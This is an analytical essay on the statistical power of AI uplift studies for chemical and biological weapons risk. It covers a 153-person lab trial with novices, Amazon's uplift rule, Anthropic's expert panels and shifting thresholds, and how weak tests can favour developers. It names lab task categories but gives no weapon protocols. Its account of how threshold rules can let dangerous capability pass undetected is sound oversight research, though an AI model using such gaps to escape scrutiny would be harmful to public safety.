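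On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 without AI to 0.78 with it. A study needs only about ten people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. On another long task, novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without it (0.53 compared with 0.58). Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had little to add because they had given every participant the key scientific paper.

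Participants knew whether they had access to AI, and some had experience testing language models, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The study also tested answers on a screen rather than physical laboratory work like that in Hong and colleagues' trial.

| Study | People or teams per arm | Observed effect | Significant? | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
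| Mouton and colleagues, 12 main teams | 4 and 8 teams | −0.22 points out of 9 | no | 1.2 points |
| OpenAI, experts | 25 | 0.88 points out of 10 | only without correction | at most 1.3 points without correction |
| OpenAI, students | 25 | 0.25 points out of 10 | no | 0.7 standard deviations without correction |
| Wan and colleagues, novices | 31, each tested with and without AI | marginal benefit | no | roughly 20 to 30 percentage points |
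| Anthropic, Opus 4 | 8 to 10 | 2.53 times | yes | 2 to 3.3 times |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4 | 8 to 10 | 1.70 times | no | 2 to 3.3 times |
| Los Alamos pilot, first attempt | 5 | 3 successes against 1 | no | none at 80% power |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people in a mixed design | odds ratio of 4.16 | yes | odds ratio of 1.8 |

### Why small studies exaggerate the effects they find

When a small study does find a significant effect, the estimate tends to be too high. Only a large observed difference can be significant in a small sample, so a moderate true effect will produce a significant result only when chance has inflated the observed difference. Statisticians sometimes call this the winner's curse.

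Suppose AI help really raises scores by half a standard deviation, and many research teams each run the same study. The table shows what the teams with a significant result would report, assuming the standard deviation is known.

| People per arm | Smallest significant difference, in standard deviations | Share of studies with a significant result | Average estimate among those studies |
|---|---|---|---|
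| 10 | 0.74 | 30% | 1.02 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 55% | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 80% | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 97% | 0.51 |

With ten people per arm, every significant estimate is at least 47% too high, and on average these estimates are double the true effect. The other 70% of studies give an average estimate of 0.28, a little over half the true effect. The average across all the studies is correct, so a reader gets a biased estimate of the danger by considering only the significant results or only the nonsignificant ones.

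The exaggeration nearly disappears when the true effect is large compared with the standard error. If AI raised scores by two standard deviations, a study with ten people per arm would detect it more than 99% of the time, so selecting only significant results would barely distort the estimate. The result of Zhang and colleagues is unlikely to owe much to the winner's curse, because it lies almost six standard errors above zero on the logarithmic scale.

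Anthropic's ratios are more vulnerable to being inflated by chance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* reports that an earlier Anthropic trial with the same kind of task gave a significant ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic included that model in the trial of Opus 4, its ratio was 1.5 and no longer significant. Such a fall would be expected if chance had inflated the first result, although different participants or changes in the grading could also have caused it. Chance may also have inflated the ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4, but that would not mean the model gave no uplift.

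Inflated estimates also make the next study too small when researchers use them to plan it, as OpenAI intended to do with its own data. If the true effect is half a standard deviation but a small study estimates a full one, a team that uses that estimate to aim for 80% power will recruit 13 people per arm and have only about 35% power.

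## What did the 153-person laboratory trial of AI help for novices show?

The largest uplift study in a physical laboratory lacked most of the weaknesses of the smaller ones. Hong and colleagues ran it for Active Site, a research non-profit, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used a power analysis to plan its size, but so few volunteers completed the work that the trial could not show whether AI had doubled their chances of doing so.

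### Design and funding

The volunteers, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI, then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were given goals but no instructions for reaching them.

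The trial had five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production are the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome, which the team registered before the trial began, was the share of people who completed all three.

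Volunteers knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who assessed their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them across the arms before assessment. While still blinded, the team replaced its planned significance test with Fisher's exact test, because so few people had succeeded, and lowered the yield required for virus production, because it had given volunteers only small amounts of DNA. Since nobody analysing the data knew who was in which arm, the team could not have chosen these changes to favour either arm.

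The industry's Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, funded the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff at several AI companies, including the three whose models the volunteers used, also helped with design and operations. This involvement gave the industry some chance to influence the trial, but registration, blinding and publication of the analysis code left little opportunity to distort the result.

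### The power analysis and what happened

To choose the sample size, the team simulated the core tasks using guesses about how many people would complete each one. It expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete all three. The team needed about 75 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test at the 5% significance level.

| Task | Internet arm, expected | Internet arm, actual | AI arm, expected | AI arm, actual |
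|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The guess for cell culture without AI was close, but the guesses for cloning and virus production were more than three times too high. The team expected AI to help most with cloning, but the AI arm did slightly worse at it.

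Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (the internet arm). The risk ratio, the AI arm's completion rate divided by the internet arm's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a one-sided P value of 0.76.

At the expected completion rates, about 14 people in the internet arm and 31 in the AI arm would have finished, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Only five people in the internet arm finished, so the AI arm would have needed 13 finishers for a significant result on Fisher's exact test. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten people in the AI arm would have finished on average, so the trial would usually have failed to detect the effect. Two more finishers in the AI arm would have put it ahead.

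Other forecasts were less optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known, though too late to change the trial's size. Their median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. At those rates, the planned test would have had about 76% power. The group's "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, gave medians of 8% and 16%, which would have meant about 45% power. The virologists were furthest from the result, at 30% and 40%.

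### Calculating power after the fact

After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the internet arm's actual completion rate of 6.6%. They report about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a completion rate of about 12%) and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3 (about 17%). Both power estimates look too high, because an exact calculation for Fisher's test gives about 24% and 58%.

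Statisticians often object to power calculations made after a study, especially when researchers use the effect they observed. Power calculated that way is just the P value in another form. A result on the edge of significance always has an "observed power" of about 50%, and a non-significant result has less, so researchers could call every non-significant study underpowered. In this trial the AI arm did slightly worse, so the observed power would be below 5%, but that figure doesn't indicate whether the trial could have detected a real benefit.

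Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake by choosing the effect sizes themselves and taking only the base rate from the data. This is a reasonable way to check whether the plan failed, although five finishers out of 76 are compatible with a true base rate of about 3% to 15%.

But power is still a poor guide to what the trial found, because it doesn't depend on the results in the AI arm. The trial would have the same power to detect a doubling whether four or 12 people with AI had finished. A doubling would be much more plausible with 12 finishers, and the confidence interval would reflect that.

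### Cell culture, partial progress and pooled results

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, which 69% of the AI arm and 55% of the internet arm completed. The P value was 0.059, just above the 0.05 threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the P value was 0.025. The AI arm also completed cell culture about six days earlier on average.

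The result for regular attenders is useful because a determined attacker wouldn't quit after a few weeks. However, it selects people by their attendance, which was determined after random assignment. Almost equal numbers dropped out of each arm, but if AI affected who kept attending, the two groups would no longer be comparable.

Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing four tasks, reasoning that each requires a different skill. That is sensible when looking for danger, but it leaves a 19% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent.

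The second sign of a benefit was partial progress. The team divided the tasks other than pipetting into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI arm than in the other arm. A Bayesian model put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

However, the AI arm's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. Someone who never starts a task fails every step of it, so the AI arm could lead at many later steps even if AI only encouraged more people to start. Getting further helps an attacker only if it eventually leads to success or makes another attempt easier.

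Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate AI's overall effect more precisely. The model allowed for differences between tasks and between people.

| Analysis | Risk ratio | 95% interval | When the team chose the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | before the trial |
| Cell culture, all volunteers | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | before unblinding |
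| Cell culture, regular attenders | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.63 | before unblinding |
| Pooled model, core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | afterwards |
| Pooled model, a typical new task | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | afterwards |

Under the model, the probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind is 85.5%. The first and last rows have the same upper limit, 2.62, by coincidence. The first row is for finishing all three core tasks, and the last is for a single task that the trial didn't include.

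Pooling the tasks produced a narrower interval but required assuming that AI's effects on different tasks are related. Volunteers succeeded far more often at pipetting and cell culture than at cloning or virus production, so much of the information probably comes from the easier tasks, even though the harder ones are the more serious obstacles.

Choosing an analysis after seeing results also weakens the evidence. Hong and colleagues decided to pool only after learning that the primary outcome had too few successes. They reduced the risk of picking a convenient answer, but could not remove it, by comparing four statistical models, choosing the one with the best predictive accuracy, and showing that all four gave similar pooled estimates. The estimate of 1.42 is a good starting point for planning another trial, but it is weaker evidence than the same number from an analysis registered in advance.

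### "No significant uplift" or "no large uplift"?

The trial found no significant uplift from AI, but it is more useful to say that AI probably didn't multiply success by more than about 2.6, because this specifies which effects the data make unlikely. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, likewise says that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect, but that a precise estimate would need more people.

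The trial looks much stronger when one measures uplift in percentage points. The AI arm's completion rate was 1.4 points lower than the control arm's, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. That rules out the 21.6-point benefit the trial was designed to detect and the 15-point benefit in the median forecasts. The low base rate made it hard to rule out a doubling of the completion rate, but that would have meant only about five more finishers among the 77 people with AI.

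Whether the trial was large enough to support a claim of safety therefore depends on the definition of dangerous uplift. The trial would pass an equivalence test if the limit were 10 percentage points, but fail if it were a doubling. In the second case, the proof-of-hazard and proof-of-safety rules would lead to opposite verdicts on the models. Hong and colleagues registered the trial as a test of whether AI improves performance, not as an equivalence test.

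The gain in percentage points shows how many more of these volunteers succeeded in eight weeks with AI. The ratio may apply better to attackers with more time or skill, who would start from a different base rate. Neither measure covers a whole attack, because the trial provided the laboratory and materials and let volunteers attempt most of the tasks separately. A small advantage at each stage could compound over a longer project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of six independent stages, it would multiply the chance of completing them all by about eight.

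The result also reflects how these novices used the models. Forty per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image, even though photographs could have helped the models find mistakes. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Because volunteers could switch between three companies' models, the trial did not assess the models separately.

### How people used the result

Forecasters treated the trial as mildly reassuring. Parry and colleagues had asked them to estimate the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They therefore regarded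 a fivefold uplift as serious, but the 2025 trial makes an uplift that large unlikely.

In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors values the result mainly as a baseline for later trials. Experts had disagreed about how well novices could do this work without AI, and the trial measured this. The author warns that such trials may underestimate what people could do with a model once they have learned to use it well, and that trials of expert teams will be harder to run. The author adds that a careful trial takes too long for a normal release schedule. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. The author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each model.

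Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published the most detailed challenge to the reassuring interpretation in November 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* says some people had taken the trial to confirm that laboratory work depends on practical know-how that a chatbot can't teach, while others thought the 2025 models weren't good enough. Their team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, examined the volunteers' notebooks and conversations with AI to find out why so many had failed at cloning.

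The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right DNA pieces. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed because they lacked practical skill. But many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had chosen both the right pieces and the right method. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%. The models had often given wrong advice on choices that required no laboratory skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

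This reanalysis makes the result less reassuring about newer models. If bad advice was the main obstacle to cloning, better models could remove it, whereas a lack of manual skill would be harder to overcome. The estimate of uplift in 2025 stays the same, because the reanalysis changes the explanation for the AI arm's cloning failures but not their number.

Active Site plans to repeat the trial. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of an AI arm to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If the base rate stayed at 6.6%, a trial of the same size would have less than a one in four chance of detecting even the 2030 increase. The team would need about 250 people per arm to have 80% power to detect a doubling.

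## How do developers turn uncertain results into threshold verdicts?

A trial with 250 people per arm takes longer than most release schedules allow, so developers usually have to judge a new model on weaker evidence. Amazon uses a statistical rule that it fixed in advance and applied in a study of 527 people. Anthropic relies more on the judgement of experts and its own staff. It applies safeguards for one threshold without waiting for proof that a model has crossed it, but for others it treats a model as below the threshold until the evidence convinces it otherwise.

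### Amazon's rule

Amazon wanted to know whether an unreleased model would help non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than 2,000 people registered for the study, and Gupta and colleagues used plans from 527 of them. Most had taken a university course in a relevant science but had not completed a degree in it.

In each of the four fields, the team formed three groups of 35 to 49 people. The control group planned with only the internet, and the treatment group had the model from the start. A crossover group planned with only the internet on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second.

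This design allowed two comparisons. The "generative" comparison tested whether people who had the model from the start wrote better plans than people who didn't. The "revisionist" comparison tested whether the crossover group's plans improved once it had the model. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed to it.

Amazon counted the uplift in a field as material only if at least one metric, such as the accuracy of one stage of the plan, met two conditions in both the generative and the revisionist comparisons. The gain had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, and it had to be at least 10% of the metric's range, which is one point on an 11-point scale.

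Gupta and colleagues chose these conditions so that a positive verdict would reflect a real improvement in the plans rather than statistical noise. They also wanted to set the criteria before collecting the data, because researchers who set them afterwards can choose criteria that fit the results. Requiring a gain of a certain size also makes sense, because a gain can be statistically significant in a large study and still be too small to matter.

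### What the conditions do to power

Adding conditions that a result must meet before it counts as dangerous makes false alarms rarer but missed dangers more common. If two independent tests each have 60% power, both will detect a real effect only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and three such tests will all detect it only 22% of the time. Less power is lost when the tests tend to agree, and none is lost if they always agree.

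Requiring two independent tests to both detect an effect lowers the chance of detection, but a developer can make up for this with larger samples. For an 80% chance that both tests detect the effect, each needs a power of √0.8, or about 89%. Each test then needs about 36% more people than a single test with 80% power.

Gupta and colleagues report no power analysis and don't state how many comparisons the Bonferroni correction covered. In the biological field, 49 people had the model from the start and 90 began without it. The experts scored each plan on about 29 metrics. If the team corrected for all of them in each comparison, every metric had to reach a significance level of about 0.17%.

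Suppose also that scores on an 11-point scale have a standard deviation of two points and the crossover group's scores on the two days correlate at 0.5. The table shows how often a single metric would satisfy the rule if the model improved it by the same amount in both comparisons.

| Conditions the metric must meet | True uplift of 1 point | True uplift of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Significant at the 5% level in the generative comparison | 88% | over 99% |
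| The same, after a Bonferroni correction for 29 metrics | 46% | 90% |
| The same, with an observed gain of at least 1 point | 46% | 90% |
| All of these in the revisionist comparison too | 26% | 87% |

Amazon defines an uplift of one point as material, yet under these assumptions a metric with a true uplift of that size would satisfy the rule about a quarter of the time. The Bonferroni correction and the second comparison account for all of the lost power. The requirement of an observed gain of one point has no further effect here, because a gain must already reach about 1.04 points to pass the corrected test.

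In a much larger study, that requirement would become the main obstacle. Because the rule compares the observed gain with the one-point limit without allowing for chance, a model with a true uplift of exactly one point would fall below the limit in about half of all studies, however many people took part.

The whole rule is less strict than the table suggests, because a model needs to cross the threshold on only one metric. A model that improves ten metrics has ten chances to cross, although those chances are not independent. The rule also detects larger effects well and has low power mainly for models close to Amazon's threshold. In return, false alarms are very rare, and fewer than one in 1,000 such studies would find material uplift if the model had no effect.

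Requiring uplift in both comparisons is the hardest condition to justify. Gupta and colleagues argue that creating a plan and refining one are different abilities, and that measuring only one would give an incomplete picture. That is a good reason to measure both, but it doesn't justify requiring uplift in both. An attacker who can use the model to write a good plan from scratch doesn't need help revising a bad one. In at least one field, the two comparisons gave statistically significant changes in opposite directions, so a large uplift in one comparison can be discounted because the other shows none.

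### Amazon's results

Material uplift was the main criterion, but for an overall finding of uplift Amazon also required that experts rate the model's instructions as expert-level in at least 10% of the assisted plans, that the model give technical instructions interactively for more than 70% of those plans, and that the plans be likely enough to work. Results in all four fields easily met the requirements about instructions.

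| Field | Material uplift | Assisted plans with expert-level instructions | Plans likely enough to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | no | 69% | on one of two measures |
| Biological | no | 19% | no |
| Radiological | yes | 68% | yes |
| Nuclear | no | 26% | no |

The radiological results crossed the threshold even though that field had the smallest treatment group, with 35 people. In the chemical field, the model improved some operational parts of existing plans by almost enough to meet the threshold, but it didn't improve the science.

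The last column depends on another strict choice. Technical and operational experts each estimated the chance that a plan would succeed, and Amazon used the lower of the two groups' averages. For the chance that a biological plan would cause mass casualties, the technical experts' average was 2.6% and the operational experts' was 19.6%. The lower figure put biology below the 4% limit, but the average of the two, 11.1%, would have been well above it.

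Amazon derived these limits from the historical record, which is a small sample. The limit for nuclear plans was 17%, because in 4 of 23 known thefts of dangerous nuclear material nobody recovered the material. The 95% interval around that rate runs from 7% to 37%. The experts estimated that the assisted plans had an 8% chance of success, which is within that interval, so it isn't certain that these plans were less likely to succeed than real attempts have been.

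Gupta and colleagues also give advice stricter than their rule. They recommend mitigation and a new test before wide release in any field that shows material uplift *or* exceeds one of the other criteria. All four fields exceeded at least two of the other criteria, so this advice would apply to all of them.

Before wider release, Amazon added safeguards where the results met or approached the limits for material uplift, most notably in the radiological field. It retrained the model on examples of the problem and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the same criteria in a follow-up test, but they give no sample size or scores for that test. The size of a retest matters under a proof-of-hazard rule. If Amazon had repeated the biological test with a third as many people, a metric with an unchanged uplift of 1.5 points would have failed to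 meet the rule more than four times out of five.

### Anthropic's threshold for known weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping novices with existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The evidence included the small trial of attack planning described earlier.

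gentic.news, an AI news site, argues that when developers can't measure a capability well, their verdicts are biased towards "not crossed". It suggests intermediate warning levels, so that uncertain evidence would lead to more caution instead of less. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 had much the same effect.

Anthropic has kept to this approach for known weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, states that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold. The company applies the safeguards anyway, and it treats later models the same way. A bigger study of novices would therefore change little for these models unless it showed convincingly that the safeguards were unnecessary.

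Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy required a yes-or-no decision on whether each model needed particular safeguards, and the company sorted its tests by whether they could "rule out" or "rule in" that a model had crossed a threshold. The version it adopted in February puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. Specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. This approach allows for evidence that doesn't fit a formula, but it makes it harder for outsiders to work out which results would have changed the verdict.

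### The higher threshold and its expert panels

Anthropic has judged every model so far to be below its higher biological and chemical threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. For Mythos Preview, it based this judgment mainly on a panel of experts and a trial with ten participants.

More than a dozen experts worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic decided to treat the ratings as a meaningful sign that the model had crossed the threshold if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. The median score was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

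This rule is clear, and the result was not close to meeting it. If a third of all qualified experts would have given the model a 4, the chance that nobody on a panel of 12 did so would be under 1%. The rule is less reliable near its threshold, because the same panel would still fall short of the four required top scores 39% of the time. The test was weaker for chemistry, since only two of the experts specialised in it. Even if both had given a 4, they would have needed a biologist to do the same to reach the minimum of three.

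The calculation also assumes that the experts are a random sample of independent judges, but Anthropic chose them, they all used the same early version of the model, and each had to decide what counts as a "rare insight".

In the trial, ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to design a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. Anthropic would have regarded even one plan that was both highly uplifted and credible as notable, provided the results differed from those of earlier models. Treating a single success as notable suits a search for danger. The graders found no such plan, but by the exact version of the rule of three, ten failures rule out only success rates above 26%. If one in ten such biologists could have produced a credible plan, there would still have been a 35% chance that a group of ten included none of them.

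A developer can reach a verdict with few participants when a model's result is far from the threshold, as a separate trial shows. Biologists each wrote a laboratory protocol for making a known virus, and graders checked it for 18 kinds of fatal error. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used an older Claude model, and six had only the internet. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 errors notable. The Mythos group averaged 4.3, and all but two of its members made at least four. Even with the widest spread of scores consistent with these figures, a 95% interval for the group's average would stay above 1.8. Comparing the group with the six people who had no AI is much less precise, with a minimum detectable effect of about 1.3 standard deviations.

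### A line that moved

As of April 2026, a model met Anthropic's higher threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as teams with expert backing, to create these new weapons. Anthropic admitted that, read very literally, this definition already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make researchers more productive. It argued that such productivity gains weren't the danger it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording.

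Anthropic concluded that its next model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, which is close to the April wording.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to the company's policy. A model now meets the threshold if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, whereas the earlier wording was "significantly help." The change is defensible, because a threshold that any useful research assistant would cross can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones. But the new wording is harder for a model to meet, and this change can affect a verdict far more than adding participants to a trial.

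### Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic releases its strongest models under two names. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the two are the same underlying model, but only Fable has the strong safeguards that make it suitable for everyone.

For version 5.1, Anthropic again found the model to be below the higher threshold. The biology experts gave it a median score of 2. Two of the three chemistry experts gave it a 3, which means its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it a 0. The chemistry scores average 2, with a 95% interval wider than the whole scale from 0 to 4. With 12 chemists who disagreed as much, the interval would run from about 1 to 3.

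The card for 5.1 also describes an exercise that bears on whether the model can replace specialists. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to develop a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with its partner in the exercise that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

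With two specialist teams and three generalist teams, no result could have been significant. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, a rank test would have given a one-sided P value of 0.10. The exercise therefore can't establish whether specialists still have an advantage. Anthropic based its verdict mainly on weaknesses that reviewers noticed, such as a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch. It judged that neither this model nor Mythos 5 had crossed the higher threshold, but it extended both models' safeguards to restrict help with research biology that could be misused.

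Outside researchers who examined the public evidence in September 2026 agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed this threshold, but objected that the verdict depended too heavily on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts. They urged Anthropic to recruit more, and criticised the company for not disclosing any independent assessment of the biological and chemical risks before release. More experts would narrow the interval around the average rating, but would not correct a mistake they all shared about what the model can do. Independent assessors might catch such a mistake.

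The exercises for the newest release, in November, were larger, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model (95% intervals of 57% to 93% and 64% to 97%). Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

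Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, agrees that the model doesn't cross the higher threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. The estimated time saved nearly doubled between the two models, and a reader can't tell whether another doubling would change the verdict. Mowshowitz expects some future model to overcome the weaknesses that Anthropic now cites, and doubts that this method will identify that model in advance.

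### When the sample is the company's own staff

Anthropic has another threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI research, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. Recent models exceed nearly all the limits in its automated tests, so those tests no longer help determine whether a model has crossed this threshold. For Mythos Preview, the company relied mainly on its experience using the model in daily work, where the model did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers. It also surveyed 18 people, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

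If these 18 respondents were a random sample of a larger staff, one yes would be compatible with a true share between 1% and 26%. After the previous survey, positive answers became rarer when Anthropic discussed them with the respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen with this survey, but it did not hold those discussions.

Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that each contribution was smaller or of a different kind than it had first seemed. Anthropic acknowledges that checking only the positive claims introduces some selection bias. If nobody looks for contributions that staff have overlooked, the checks can only lower the estimate of the model's ability.

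Anthropic also measured how fast its models were improving on a large set of benchmarks. Depending on where it divided the timeline, progress in the latest period was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. The company concluded that AI had not caused the pace to double. Its most direct evidence was that people involved in the advances said AI had not helped them significantly, but it concedes that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. Its staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also depends on computing power.

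In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic again declined to declare the threshold crossed, and Mowshowitz disagreed. The estimate was just below the threshold, but its range extended well above it, so the model would have counted as over the threshold under a rule requiring proof of safety.

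### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a comparison of the rules

OpenAI has handled uncertainty in different ways. In 2025 it judged o3 unable to give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, despite the model's strong test scores. In 2026 it tightened security around Astra without waiting for proof that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Further tests showed weeks later that it had.

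Google DeepMind uses its evaluations to check whether a model is approaching a threshold as well as whether it has crossed one. This can reduce the harm from a weak test, because a developer needs less evidence to conclude that a model is close to a threshold than that it has crossed it, and so can start preparing safeguards earlier.

The companies also disagree about what makes a model dangerous. Gupta and colleagues compared the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, some in older versions. Only Amazon's requires that a model help people produce and use such weapons *reliably*. A model that greatly improved people's plans but seldom led to a workable one could therefore cross another company's threshold and remain below Amazon's.

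| Developer and threshold | What someone must show | If the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, help for non-experts with weapons | that the uplift is significant, large enough and present in both comparisons | the model counts as below, though Amazon may add safeguards after a near miss |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | that the model can't significantly help people with basic training | Anthropic applies the safeguards |
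| Anthropic, new kinds of weapons | that the model can replace scarce specialists | the model counts as below, with some extra safeguards since Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic, faster AI research | that AI itself has caused a lasting doubling of the pace | the model counts as below, and Anthropic reports less confidence |
| OpenAI, "Critical" hacking ability, in the case of Astra | that the model has not reached the level | OpenAI tightens security while it continues testing |

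## Do developers gain from weak tests, and do they choose them?

Several of these rules leave a model below its threshold when the evidence is unclear, so a developer may benefit from a test that is too weak to produce a clear result. Critics who say that weak tests suit developers may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
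| Weak tests favour developers in effect | A rule that counts unclear results as "below", and models that a larger test would have placed above the threshold |
| Developers have an incentive to keep tests weak | Developers choose the sample size, pay for the safeguards and bear little of the harm from a missed danger |
| Developers keep tests weak on purpose | Records of a developer rejecting a larger test because of what it might find, or samples that are consistently smaller where a positive result would be costly |

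Developers gain from weak tests wherever they use a proof-of-hazard rule, as a matter of arithmetic. No one knows how often a small sample has changed a real verdict, because finding out would require a second, much larger test of the same model.

### An older case from fisheries and pollution

Environmental scientists faced this problem decades ago. In *Statistical power analysis can improve fisheries research and management*, Peterman (1990) surveyed papers in fisheries and aquatic science that had failed to find some effect. Of these, 98% did not report statistical power, yet 52% drew conclusions as if there were no effect. Peterman warned that such studies could miss harm from industrial waste or fishing.

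In fisheries, who gained from a missed effect depended on the default policy. According to Hilborn and Peterman's *The Development of Scientific Advice with Incomplete Information*, managers commonly kept the existing fishing regime unless strong evidence showed it had to change. Weak surveys seldom produce strong evidence, so this practice favoured people who wanted to keep fishing.

M'Gonigle, Jamieson and colleagues (1994), in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, make the same point about pollution. They argue that Canadian regulation had "a perhaps unintended but, nonetheless, de facto bias" towards industry, and attribute it partly to the neglect of statistical power. One of their examples is the mistaken conclusion that chlorine compounds in waste from pulp mills on Canada's west coast were harmless. In 1989 the government closed several crab, prawn and shrimp fisheries there because of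 dioxin from the mills. The industry's own council estimated that meeting one proposed limit on such waste would cost British Columbia's mills a billion dollars.

In both cases, the bias could arise without anyone planning it. Most of the papers in Peterman's survey came from scientists, who had no obvious reason to protect fishing fleets.

### The incentive in numbers

A small model shows how the decision rule affects the sample size a developer would prefer. Suppose an uplift of half a standard deviation is dangerous. The developer runs an uplift study with *n* people per arm and pays $10,000 for each participant. If the verdict is that the model has crossed the threshold, safeguards and delay cost the developer another $20 million. These amounts are invented. The developer's expected cost is

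$20,000 × *n* + $20 million × the chance of the verdict "above"

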